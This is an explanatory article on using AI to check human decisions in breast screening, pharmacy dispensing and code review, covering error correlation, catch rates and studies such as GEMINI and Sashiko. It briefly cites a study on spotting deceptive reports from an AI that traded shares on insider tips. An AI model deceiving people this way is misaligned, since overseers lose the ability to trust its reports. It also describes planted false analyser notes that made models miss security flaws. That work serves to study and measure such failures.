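# AI as a Second Reviewer of Human Decisions in Radiology, Pharmacy and Code Review

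## What does it mean for AI to check a human decision?

In an AI second review, software checks a person's decision before it takes effect. Developers have built such checks for mammograms, filled prescriptions and code changes, hoping to catch errors the person missed.

Radiologists in Germany's breast cancer screening programme can use software called Vara MG to check their reading of a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If a radiologist marks an examination as normal but the software has scored it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist has to look again and accept or reject the suggestion. No alert appears if the radiologist has already called the examination suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 260,739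 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist had read with this software. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of them, 541 women came back for further tests, and 204 of those women had breast cancer. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed. That may be a little generous, since two radiologists read every German mammogram and the other one could have noticed some of these cancers.

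### Double-checking before AI

People in radiology, pharmacy and programming checked each other's work long before software could. A radiologist in a screening programme reads hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, and can easily miss the rare one that does. In Europe, two people therefore read each mammogram and a third, the arbiter, settles disagreements, while in the United States one reader is the norm (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023, *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*). The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest using two readers rather than one.

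A second reader finds more cancers but also raises more false suspicions. If a screening programme recalls (calls back for further tests) every woman whose images either reader finds suspicious, it recalls more healthy women, and the European Commission gives this as the reason for adding arbitration or a consensus discussion. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that, in one Dutch region, a second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 cancers per 1,000 screens and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%.

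Pharmacists distinguish between a clinical check, of whether the medicine suits the patient, and an accuracy check, of whether the medicine in the container is the one on the prescription. The British competence standard, National Occupational Standards' *Undertake the final accuracy check of dispensed medicines and products*, requires the accuracy checker to make sure that someone has already done the clinical check. In an American pharmacy, a technician typically fills the prescription and lays out the paperwork, the labelled container and the stock bottle for a pharmacist to compare. The law requires the pharmacist's comparison, according to *The Pharmacist’s Final Check*, a Kendall Hunt textbook chapter. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, by Lester, Rowell and colleagues, cites estimates that pharmacists spend 30% to 48% of their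 time on this check and that 1.5% of prescriptions still go out with a dispensing error.

Hospitals add a further check for drugs such as insulin and chemotherapy, often by a second nurse. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* calls a second check independent only if both people verify the details separately, without knowing each other's result. Holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to confirm that it contains five units of insulin, an example from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Independent Double Checks*, is not an independent check because the colleague has been told what to expect. The same guidance cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 80% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity, but only 15% when it didn't. Fully independent checks seem to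 be rare on the wards. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent.

Programmers call their version code review. An author proposes a change (a "pull request"), one or more colleagues read it and comment, the author revises it, and the change becomes part of the program once the reviewers accept it. The practice goes back to a 1976 paper by Fagan on inspections at IBM, a staged procedure that could take up to three percent of a project's effort. Today's reviews are lighter, and finding bugs is only one of their purposes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists spreading knowledge and sharing ownership of the code. According to research summarised in *The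 End of Code Review* (2026), reviewers mostly offer style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent, and seldom catch deep errors of logic. Unlike a second radiologist, whose one job is to find cancer, a code reviewer has several jobs, and software that only finds bugs takes over just one of them.

### Where the AI comes in

The same software can be used at different points in this work, and the important differences are when people see its result and what the result can affect. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies covering about a million screens, groups the uses into three types: AI as an independent reader, AI marks shown during the reading, and triage, in which the AI's score determines how many people, if any, read an image. Two arrangements that use the AI only after people have finished need separate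 mention.

One is the German alarm on disagreement, which goes to the person who made the decision. It goes off only when that person has judged a case normal and the software flags it as suspicious, so it can only add recalls.

In the other, the AI reads the mammogram after two people have read it and any arbitration is over. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, which tried this with 10,889 women in Scotland. People saw the AI's result only when it indicated recall and the human readers had decided against it. Two or three arbiters then looked at those cases again.

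AI can also take the second reader's place. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) simulated this arrangement using the records of 50,000 women at two London centres. They paired the first reader's original decision with a reading by Google's software and had pairs of human readers arbitrate. Arbitration covered only disagreements at one centre and every proposed recall at the other. The AI's reading could contradict either a recall or a normal reading by the first reader.

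In a different arrangement, people see the AI's advice before they decide. Some mammography software displays marks and scores while the radiologist reads the images. In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists saw the AI's verdict next to photographs of the pills and then accepted or rejected the fill.

AI can also remove cases from human view. In radiology triage, the software declares some examinations normal and nobody reads them. The share of examinations removed this way ranged from 20% to 70% in the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed. In programming, Newman and colleagues describe how StrongDM, a software company, forbids human review in the instructions to its coding agents, whereas the Debian project requires human review of every change.

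AI acts as a second reviewer when it raises an alarm on disagreement, adds a reading or replaces the second reader, because in each case a person has reached a decision before the AI's result has any effect. A screening service that replaces its second reader gains an AI check but loses a human one, so a trial of this arrangement shows whether software checks as well as a colleague does, but not how many errors an extra check would stop. Advice before the decision is not second review because there is no finished decision to check. Removing cases from view is not second review either, because no person decides on them. Both are still useful comparisons because a hospital might buy them instead. In its guidance, the European Commission suggests adding AI support to double reading and suggests against a single reader with AI, though it rates the certainty of the evidence as very low in both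 cases.

Real products mix these arrangements. Vara MG also put a "normal" tag on 59.4% of the examinations in the AI group, and radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they opened the images. A radiologist who opened an untagged examination already knew that the software had not cleared it. The later alert was a second review of a reading that the radiologist had begun with some information from the AI.

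In programming, whether an AI reviewer is checking a human decision depends on who wrote the code. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* is an AI system that reviews proposed changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. When a person wrote the change, Sashiko checks a human decision before it takes effect, usually while human reviewers are reading the same change. When an AI wrote it, the human reviewer checks the AI's work.

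### Four outcomes

Most of the time the person is right, the AI raises no objection, and the decision stands. The cases that matter end in one of four ways. If the person is wrong, the AI may flag the decision and the person corrects it (an error caught), or the AI may find nothing either (an error missed by both). If the person is right but the AI objects, the person can dismiss the false alarm or give in to it and change a right decision to a wrong one (a harmful reversal).

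The GEMINI study gives counts for three of these. The AI flagged 1,345 decisions not to recall. The arbiters recalled 55 of those women, and 11 had cancer, so the review caught 11 errors. The other 44 had no cancer, so their recalls were harmful reversals, although the harm in screening is usually limited to extra tests, worry and sometimes a biopsy. The arbiters dismissed the remaining 1,290 alarms. They needed half a minute or less for 63% of the reviews, and their most common reason for dismissal was that earlier mammograms showed no change. De Vries and colleagues could not yet count the cancers that both the people and the AI missed, because the three-year follow-up was still to come. Such cancers surface later, some as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds after a normal result.

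The follow-up may also show that some of the 1,290 dismissed alarms were correct. When a person overrides a correct alarm, the error gets through as if the AI had never flagged it.

### Measuring a checker

In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, each pharmacist judged 100 filled prescriptions with AI advice. The advice was as follows.

| | Wrong fill | Right fill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises rejecting | 22 | 16 | 38 |
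| AI advises accepting | 2 | 60 | 62 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a checker detects, which in this set is 22 of 24, or 92%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it passes, here 60 of 76, or 79%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that point to a real problem, here 22 of 38, or 58%. The base rate is the share of all cases that have a problem, here 24%.

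These figures do not describe the tool in ordinary use, because the model was right 98.46% of the time and the researchers picked cases so that pharmacists would see many of its mistakes. They also included far more wrong fills than a pharmacy would see, and positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If a checker with the sensitivity and specificity in the table reviewed 10,000 prescriptions that pharmacists had already approved, and 1.5% of them were wrong, it would flag about 138 of the 150 errors and about 2,074 of the 9,850 correct prescriptions. Only about one alarm in sixteen would identify a real error. Errors are nearly always rare in a second review, because the first reviewer has already removed most of them. Long runs of false alarms can make people less responsive to alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue.

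Whoever runs the system can choose the score at which it raises an alarm. With a stricter threshold, the system raises fewer false alarms but usually catches fewer errors. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* describes a screening service in which the AI flagged about 11% of double-read cases during the pilots. Before routine use, the team chose a stricter threshold to suit the staff's workload, and the share fell to 7.4%.

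A positive predictive value depends on which cases are counted. De Vries and colleagues report 20% for the added AI reading, based on 11 cancers among 55 recalls. Arbiters had selected those recalls from 1,345 AI alarms, and the same 11 cancers make up 0.8% of the alarms.

### From the AI's accuracy to the errors that remain

Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and an AI finds 90 of the same 100. The AI might find all 80 that the radiologist found and 10 of the 20 that the radiologist missed. Or it might find 70 of the 80 and all 20 that the radiologist missed. Its sensitivity is 90% either way, but it catches half of the radiologist's errors in the first case and all of them in the second. The share of a person's errors that the AI flags is its catch rate, which can't be calculated from sensitivity alone.

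To measure an AI's catch rate, researchers need cases that people got wrong. The Linux Foundation had such cases in kernel bugs that developers had since found and fixed. Sashiko detected 53.6% of these bugs. Human reviewers had missed all of them, so this figure is a catch rate.

An AI's correct alert helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. In the London study, the first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared as interval cancers, but human arbitration reduced that figure to 8.8%. Across all types of cancer, the arbiters overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly favoured recall. The software's location errors partly excuse this, since it had not marked the cancer in the right place in 36 of the 84 cases where Warren and colleagues could compare locations. The arbiters also rejected 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls that the AI had proposed for women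 without cancer. Specificity rose from 88.2%, when either reader's suspicion was enough for recall, to 96.8% after arbitration. Testing the software alone would not reveal the cancers lost or the unnecessary recalls avoided at arbitration.

A false alarm from an AI can lead a competent person to abandon a right answer. In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists working alone accepted 94.6% of correct fills. When the AI wrongly advised rejection without showing a confidence level, they accepted 81.2%. The advice came before the pharmacists decided, so the drop doesn't directly measure how often a second review would cause harmful reversals. People may also work less carefully from the start if they expect the software to catch their mistakes. Researchers call this complacency, and it changes the number of errors that reach the AI.

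## How much can a second check reduce errors in principle?

Five numbers determine how many errors remain after an AI second review. Let e be the person's error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong before the AI checks them. The AI flags a share c of these errors (the catch rate), and the person acts on a share r of these correct alarms. The AI also flags a share f of the correct decisions, and the person acts on a share v of these false alarms.

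An error disappears only if the AI flags it and the person acts on the alarm. That happens to a share cr of the errors, so e(1 − cr) of all decisions stay wrong. Harmful reversals add another (1 − e)fv. Together:

error rate after review = e(1 − cr) + (1 − e)fv

As an invented example, suppose pharmacists approve 10,000 filled prescriptions and 100 contain the wrong drug, so e is 1%. The AI flags 80 of the 100, and the pharmacists act on 90% of those alarms, which corrects 72 errors and leaves 28. The AI also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct prescriptions. The pharmacists wrongly accept 5% of these 198 false alarms and send about 10 correct prescriptions back to be filled again. The number of wrong decisions falls from 100 to about 38, but the pharmacists have to review 278 alarms, only 29% of which are correct.

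If the AI caught 30% of the errors instead of 80%, about 83 wrong decisions would remain. If it caught 80% but the pharmacists acted on only half of the correct alarms, about 70 would remain. Even an AI that flags every error can remove at most half of them if people dismiss half of its correct alarms.

Suppose the pharmacy chooses a less strict alarm threshold, which raises c to 90% and f to 6%. The pharmacists now correct 81 errors but make about 30 harmful reversals, so 49 wrong decisions remain instead of 38. If the extra alarms also made the pharmacists less responsive, reducing r to 75%, 62 would remain.

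### When a check stops helping

A review reduces the number of errors only if people correct more errors than they create by accepting false alarms, that is, if ecr is greater than (1 − e)fv. The pharmacists in the example correct 72 errors and create 10. If they had made fewer errors initially, they would have had fewer to correct, but they would have created almost as many new ones. If they were wrong in fewer than about 14 of their 10,000 decisions, the same AI would cause more errors than it prevented. The check could therefore help a tired pharmacist but make a very careful one slightly less accurate.

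Complacency can cancel the benefit too. To find how many more errors a person could make before that happened, set the error rate after review equal to the original rate e and solve for the new rate, e′, at which the person would then be working:

e′ = (e − fv) / (1 − cr − fv)

If the AI catches 80% of errors, the gain disappears when the pharmacists' error rate, e′, reaches about 3.2%, three times the original rate. If it catches 30%, the gain disappears at about 1.2%, so even slight complacency could cancel it. The calculation assumes that the AI catches the new errors as often as the old ones, which may be too pessimistic if the new errors are simple slips that software finds easily.

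The formula so far counts a wrong drug and a needless refill as one error each, though a wrong drug can kill a patient and a refill takes a few minutes. Counted this way, the extra AI reading in the GEMINI study created four new errors for every one it prevented, but few people would give a needless recall the same weight as a missed cancer. An evaluator can account for this by multiplying each term of the formula by the severity of that kind of error before adding them up.

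Errors of the same kind also differ in importance. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites an analysis of IBM's problem reports in which a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years. A code reviewer who found all of these faults and no others would catch a third of the total but prevent almost no failures for the program's users.

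### How shared mistakes lower the catch rate

An AI catches fewer of a person's errors if it tends to miss the same things. Suppose a radiologist misses a share p of cancers and an AI misses a share q. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is pq. With p and q at 20%, that is 4% of all cancers. The AI then finds 80% of the cancers that the radiologist missed, the same share as it finds of all cancers.

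Error correlation changes this. The coefficient φ is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables, here whether the radiologist missed a cancer and whether the AI missed it. It is 0 if the misses are independent, 1 if the two miss exactly the same cancers, and negative if the AI tends to find what the radiologist misses. The share of cancers that both miss is

P(both miss) = pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

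and the catch rate is 1 − P(both miss)/p. With φ at 0.4, joint misses rise from 4% to 10.4% of cancers and the catch rate falls from 80% to 48%. The AI's own sensitivity is still 80%.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of φ. The last column applies each catch rate to the pharmacy example, where pharmacists made 100 errors before the review.

| φ | Both miss | Catch rate | Wrong decisions after review |
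|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 38 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 64% | 52 |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 48% | 67 |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 110 |

With φ at 1 the AI catches nothing, and the harmful reversals leave the pharmacists with more errors than they started with.

The same φ lowers the catch rate more when the person rarely errs. If the radiologist missed only 1% of cancers and the AI still missed 20%, a φ of 0.1 would cut the share of the radiologist's misses that the AI catches from 80% to 40%, and a φ of 0.2 would cut it to almost zero. A φ from one hospital is therefore hard to interpret without the two miss rates.

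A less accurate AI can also be the better reviewer if its errors are less correlated with the human's. If a radiologist misses 20% of cancers, an AI that misses 10%, with a correlation of φ = 0.4 between its misses and the radiologist's, catches 66% of the cancers the radiologist misses. An AI that misses 30% of cancers, independently of the radiologist, catches 70%. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi made this argument about early mammography software in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). They thought that an algorithm that was especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful, even if it did much worse on most others.

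Strigini and colleagues also distinguished noticing a suspicious feature from judging it correctly. The software they studied helped only with noticing, so a radiologist who saw the mark but judged the feature harmless would still miss the cancer. This lowers r in the formula for the error rate. They doubted that testing the reader and the software separately could predict how they would perform together, because the reader might work differently with the software.

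### Why independent work produces the same mistakes

The mathematics of shared errors comes largely from software engineering. In N-version programming, which engineers proposed in 1978, several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, they fail together on one in a million.

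Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even teams that never communicate should expect a worse result. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

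The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail as well.

The same holds for a radiologist and an AI. Suppose one cancer in five is faint, and each of them misses 70% of the faint cancers and 7.5% of the rest. Each misses 20% overall. Neither influences the other, yet both miss about 10% of the cancers instead of the 4% expected if their misses were independent, and φ is about 0.39. Hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has decided prevents the radiologist from copying it, but doesn't make faint cancers easier to see.

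Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with an imaginary program that has five possible inputs. One version fails 0.58% of the time, and two versions fail together 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A second version would work in only about a third of the cases where the first fails.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, since their probability varies from input to input. This is a fair objection to φ, because two AI systems could have the same φ with a radiologist even if one tends to miss the same slow-growing cancers as the radiologist and the other tends to miss the same dangerous ones.

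In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program for the same task without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

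Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on about 127 inputs.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and the shared faults they analysed occurred in programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but a computer's limited precision makes it give wrong answers in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification. They cautioned that they had studied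 a single small problem and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile.

Littlewood and colleagues report that when researchers combined the 27 programs in threes and took the majority answer, the combinations were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. However, some combinations were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs, so the average gain is not guaranteed for any particular system.

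AI coding agents share mistakes too. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 AI-written programs. At least two programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different programming languages did not reliably prevent such overlap. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages for which φ had a value, 81 had a φ of exactly 1. A company that uses one AI developer's model to check code written by another's can't assume that the two make different mistakes.

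Majority voting among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one of the 48 programs, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures.

If chance differences between teams aren't enough, a project can require the teams to work differently. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt–Lee model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the covariance between the two patterns replaces the variance in the original model. If one method is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

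In second review, unlike N-version programming, both parties examine the same piece of work. The closest model is in Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, which applies the mathematics to two fault-finding procedures used on one program. Repeating a procedure brings diminishing returns, because the faults left after the first round tend to be the ones it is bad at finding. A different procedure that is good at finding those faults can catch more than it would if the two procedures missed faults independently. Littlewood and colleagues thought this was more achievable for fault-finding than for separately written programs. Their result gives some reason to choose an AI that works differently from a radiologist over a second radiologist, provided that the AI's weaknesses are also different.

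### When people misjudge the overlap

Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and their errors are independent, it rises to 83.1%. If the AI just reproduces the doctor's judgement, the probability stays at 6.5%.

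People often fail to allow for the correlation between sources, which is called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI who each draw on a common pool of clues. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but treats the two as independent, so they count the shared clues twice.

If the overlap is below one half, the AI's advice improves the person's estimates however weak the AI is. Above one half, a weak AI makes the estimates worse, and the advice helps only if the AI is capable enough for its new information to outweigh the double-counting. The required capability rises with the overlap. Suppose a person's own evidence is as informative as what they knew beforehand. At an overlap of 0.67, the AI must be at least about two-thirds as informative as the person's evidence to help. Above 0.75,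 either the person alone or the AI alone always does better than the assisted person.

In the extreme case where the AI repeats all of this person's evidence and adds none of its own, the person's expected squared error rises by only about 11%.

The model describes advice that a person blends into an estimate, so it applies only loosely to second review. When a second reviewer raises an alarm only if it disagrees, people can't mistake the alarm for agreement, but they can mistake the absence of an alarm for independent confirmation. If the radiologist and the AI each miss 20% of cancers and φ is 0.4, a screening manager who assumed independence would expect 4% of cancers to get past both, but the true figure is 10.4%.

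Even someone who combines evidence perfectly may not know how good the AI is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can be sure of benefiting from the AI's predictions. They assume the person knows their own accuracy and can see how the AI's predictions relate to their own, but knows only a lower limit on how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth.

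If the errors of the person and the AI are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person can guarantee a gain in average accuracy. They first remove from the AI's prediction whatever their own estimate already implied, then shift their estimate slightly in the direction of the new information that remains. The shift has to be small enough to be safe even if the AI is only as good as the guaranteed minimum.

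If the person's and the AI's errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only under a stricter condition. The covariance of their errors must be smaller than the product of the AI's guaranteed covariance with the truth and the share of variation in the person's estimates that is noise. An accurate person's estimates contain little noise, so even a small amount of shared error can remove the guarantee. The AI may still help such a person, but they can't be sure in advance that it will.

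Byun and Wilder extend the argument to yes-or-no decisions. Under their rule, which resembles a cautious second review, the person's decision stands unless the combined evidence favours changing it under every assumption about the AI's quality that the person considers possible. However, in both sets of forecasts they examined, the errors of people and language models were positively correlated, and changing the prompt made the correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts.

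## Do people and AI make the same mistakes?

People and AI miss many of the same things, but their misses rarely overlap completely. The best measurements of this overlap come from breast screening, where researchers can wait a few years and then see which cancers each reader missed.

### Cancers that people and software miss

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography software on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services, most of them taken in 2015 and 2016. The women's records covered the next 39 months, long enough to include the next routine screen, and showed that 2,001 of them had cancer. The services found 876 of the cancers at the original screen and 789 at the next one. The other 336 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens.

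The software's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%, or about 1,000 more false alarms among the healthy women. Both sensitivities look poor because they include cancers that doctors diagnosed up to three years later, some of which were not visible on the original images.

Splitting the cancers by date of diagnosis shows the overlap between human and AI misses. The AI flagged 91.3% of the cancers that the services diagnosed at the time, 25.0% of the interval cancers and 25.1% of those found at the next screen. It therefore flagged about 280 cancers that the services had not diagnosed at the time and missed about 76 that they had. If every later diagnosis counts as a human miss, the AI's catch rate was 25%, less than half its sensitivity, and φ was about 0.66. Some of this correlation comes from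 cancers that were still invisible or had not yet formed, because neither people nor software could have found them. Excluding these cancers would raise the catch rate, but nobody knows how many there were.

A radiologist could not have acted on all of these alarms, because the software sometimes marked the wrong place. Among the interval cancers it flagged, it marked the correct breast in 88.0% but the exact lesion in only 58.1%.

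Kelly and colleagues also counted the cancers that two pairs of readers would have sent on for arbitration or further tests. One pair was the first reader and the second human reader, and the other was the first reader and the AI. The pair with the AI found 231 cancers that the two people missed, but it missed 40 that they found. High-risk cancers, meaning invasive or high-grade ones, made up 215 of the 231 and 35 of the 40. A service that replaced its second reader with this software would find more cancers overall but miss some high-risk ones that it now finds.

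The comparison favours the AI in two ways. The AI flagged 6.5% of women, against 5.5% for the first reader, and any reader who flags more women will find some extra cancers. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, while the AI could not. Some of the AI's advantage over a second person may come from that independence, and a service could get the same benefit by hiding the first decision from its second reader.

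People and the software also work from different information, which probably explains some of the false alarms that one raises and the other doesn't. The software uses only the four current images, whereas a human reader can usually compare them with earlier ones. Among women attending their first screen, who have no earlier images, the first reader recalled 11.8% and the AI 7.1%, yet the AI found at least as many cancers. Among women who had been screened before, the AI recalled more women than the human readers did.

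The overlap between human and AI errors also depends on the AI's alarm threshold, and a threshold chosen on old images may not suit new ones. In the winter of 2023–24, Kelly and colleagues ran the software on 9,266 new mammograms at 12 London screening sites, without showing the results to the readers. They had set the thresholds using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers chose stricter thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

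The software still ranked cancers above normal images as well as before. Kelly and colleagues suspect that newer X-ray machines had raised its scores, and human readers had become more selective. A hospital that buys the software can't assume that a catch rate measured on 2016 images will hold for its own images. The live phase included only 73 cancers, too few to measure the overlap again.

### Different mistakes and the limit they set

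*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. At least three paid online raters answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. The human answer was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different questions. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%.

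On the questions set aside for testing, errors correlated at φ = 0.41 between people and a model, and at φ = 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models' mistakes resembled each other more than they resembled people's, even though the models came from different developers. On seven of the eight sets of questions, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although people were less accurate overall. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that are hard for models, so these correlations may not apply to easier work.

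People and Sonnet made different mistakes partly because they differed in how cautious they were. On one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two unsafe tasks that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. On reports from an AI that traded shares on insider tips, Sonnet had the lower threshold for calling a report deceptive. It wrongly called 31 reports deceptive that people judged correctly, and it caught four deceptive ones that people missed. A low φ can therefore come from different thresholds, even if people and the AI detect the same things.

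Shi and colleagues use "oracle accuracy" for the share of questions that at least one of two sources answers correctly, which is the highest accuracy the two could achieve together. For the people and Sonnet it was 78.0%, the sum of the 65.3% that Sonnet got right and the 12.7% that only the people got right. To reach that figure, a referee would have to pick the correct answer every time the two disagreed and one was right.

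Oracle accuracy is an upper limit, and it can be misleading because random guesses raise it. If every question had a yes-or-no answer and Sonnet were paired with coin flips, the flips would be right on half of the questions Sonnet got wrong. The oracle accuracy would then be about 83%, which is higher than when Sonnet was paired with the people.

Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly by comparing how confident each source was, but these fell far short of the limit. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone. Confidence was a weak guide to which answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence would rank the right one higher about 73% of the time,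 compared with 50% by chance. For human answers, agreement among the raters would rank the right one higher 64% of the time.

### Look-alike pills

There is much less evidence from pharmacy. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) examined the errors a pill-recognition model made on 300 photographs of filled prescriptions, which they had selected to include many of its mistakes. In 93% of its errors, the model confused two medicines of the same colour and shape. The pills differed only in shape in another 5% of errors and only in colour in 2%, and the model never confused pills that differed in both.

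Pills that look alike may mislead a hurried pharmacist as well as the AI, which would make the AI weakest where the pharmacist most needs it. But a pharmacist can read the letters or numbers stamped on a pill, and so may easily tell apart two round white tablets that the AI confuses.

Fifty pharmacists judged fills from the same set of photographs, so the experiment could in principle have measured whether they and the AI make the same mistakes. But the published counts don't match the stated design. The design implies that the model wrongly rejected a correct fill in about 800 trials per AI condition, while the results list 76 such trials for one condition and 90 for the other. Until Kim and colleagues explain the discrepancy, readers can't use the table to work out how often pharmacists and the AI were both wrong about the same fill.

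### When the checker reads the first person's reasons

A reviewer can also adopt mistakes from the person whose work it is checking. A programmer who proposes a change usually adds a commit message, which describes what the change does and why. In at least one case, Sashiko, the AI reviewer for the Linux kernel, accepted a claim in a commit message without checking it. If such a claim is wrong, the reviewer makes the same mistake as the programmer.

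Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured a similar habit in language models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. The models read each function together with notes attributed to a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some of the notes were true, but Liu and Gao had invented others to give either a false assurance (that the code checks a value before using it) or a false alarm (that such a check is missing). A model could disprove the invented notes by reading the function.

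The false assurances made some models miss more flaws. The model deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true, but 64% when they gave false assurances about the same operations. In a follow-up with seven more models, four lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly lower any model's accuracy. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the repaired functions after a false alarm, compared with 67% after true notes. The alarm seems to have led the model to look for the supposedly missing check and find it.

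In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify every claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check for one. This is a problem in a second reviewer, because people normally submit work they believe is right, and their explanations consist largely of assurances.

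However, hiding the explanation can also make a model miss flaws. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, deepseek-chat detected 10 percentage points fewer flaws in the cases where the assurances had been true. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify worked well at first, but the gain was smaller on new code and could have been chance. Checking the claims in a separate step and then showing the model which ones the code contradicted worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66% in a test on new code that included false assurances. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that smaller gain could have been chance.

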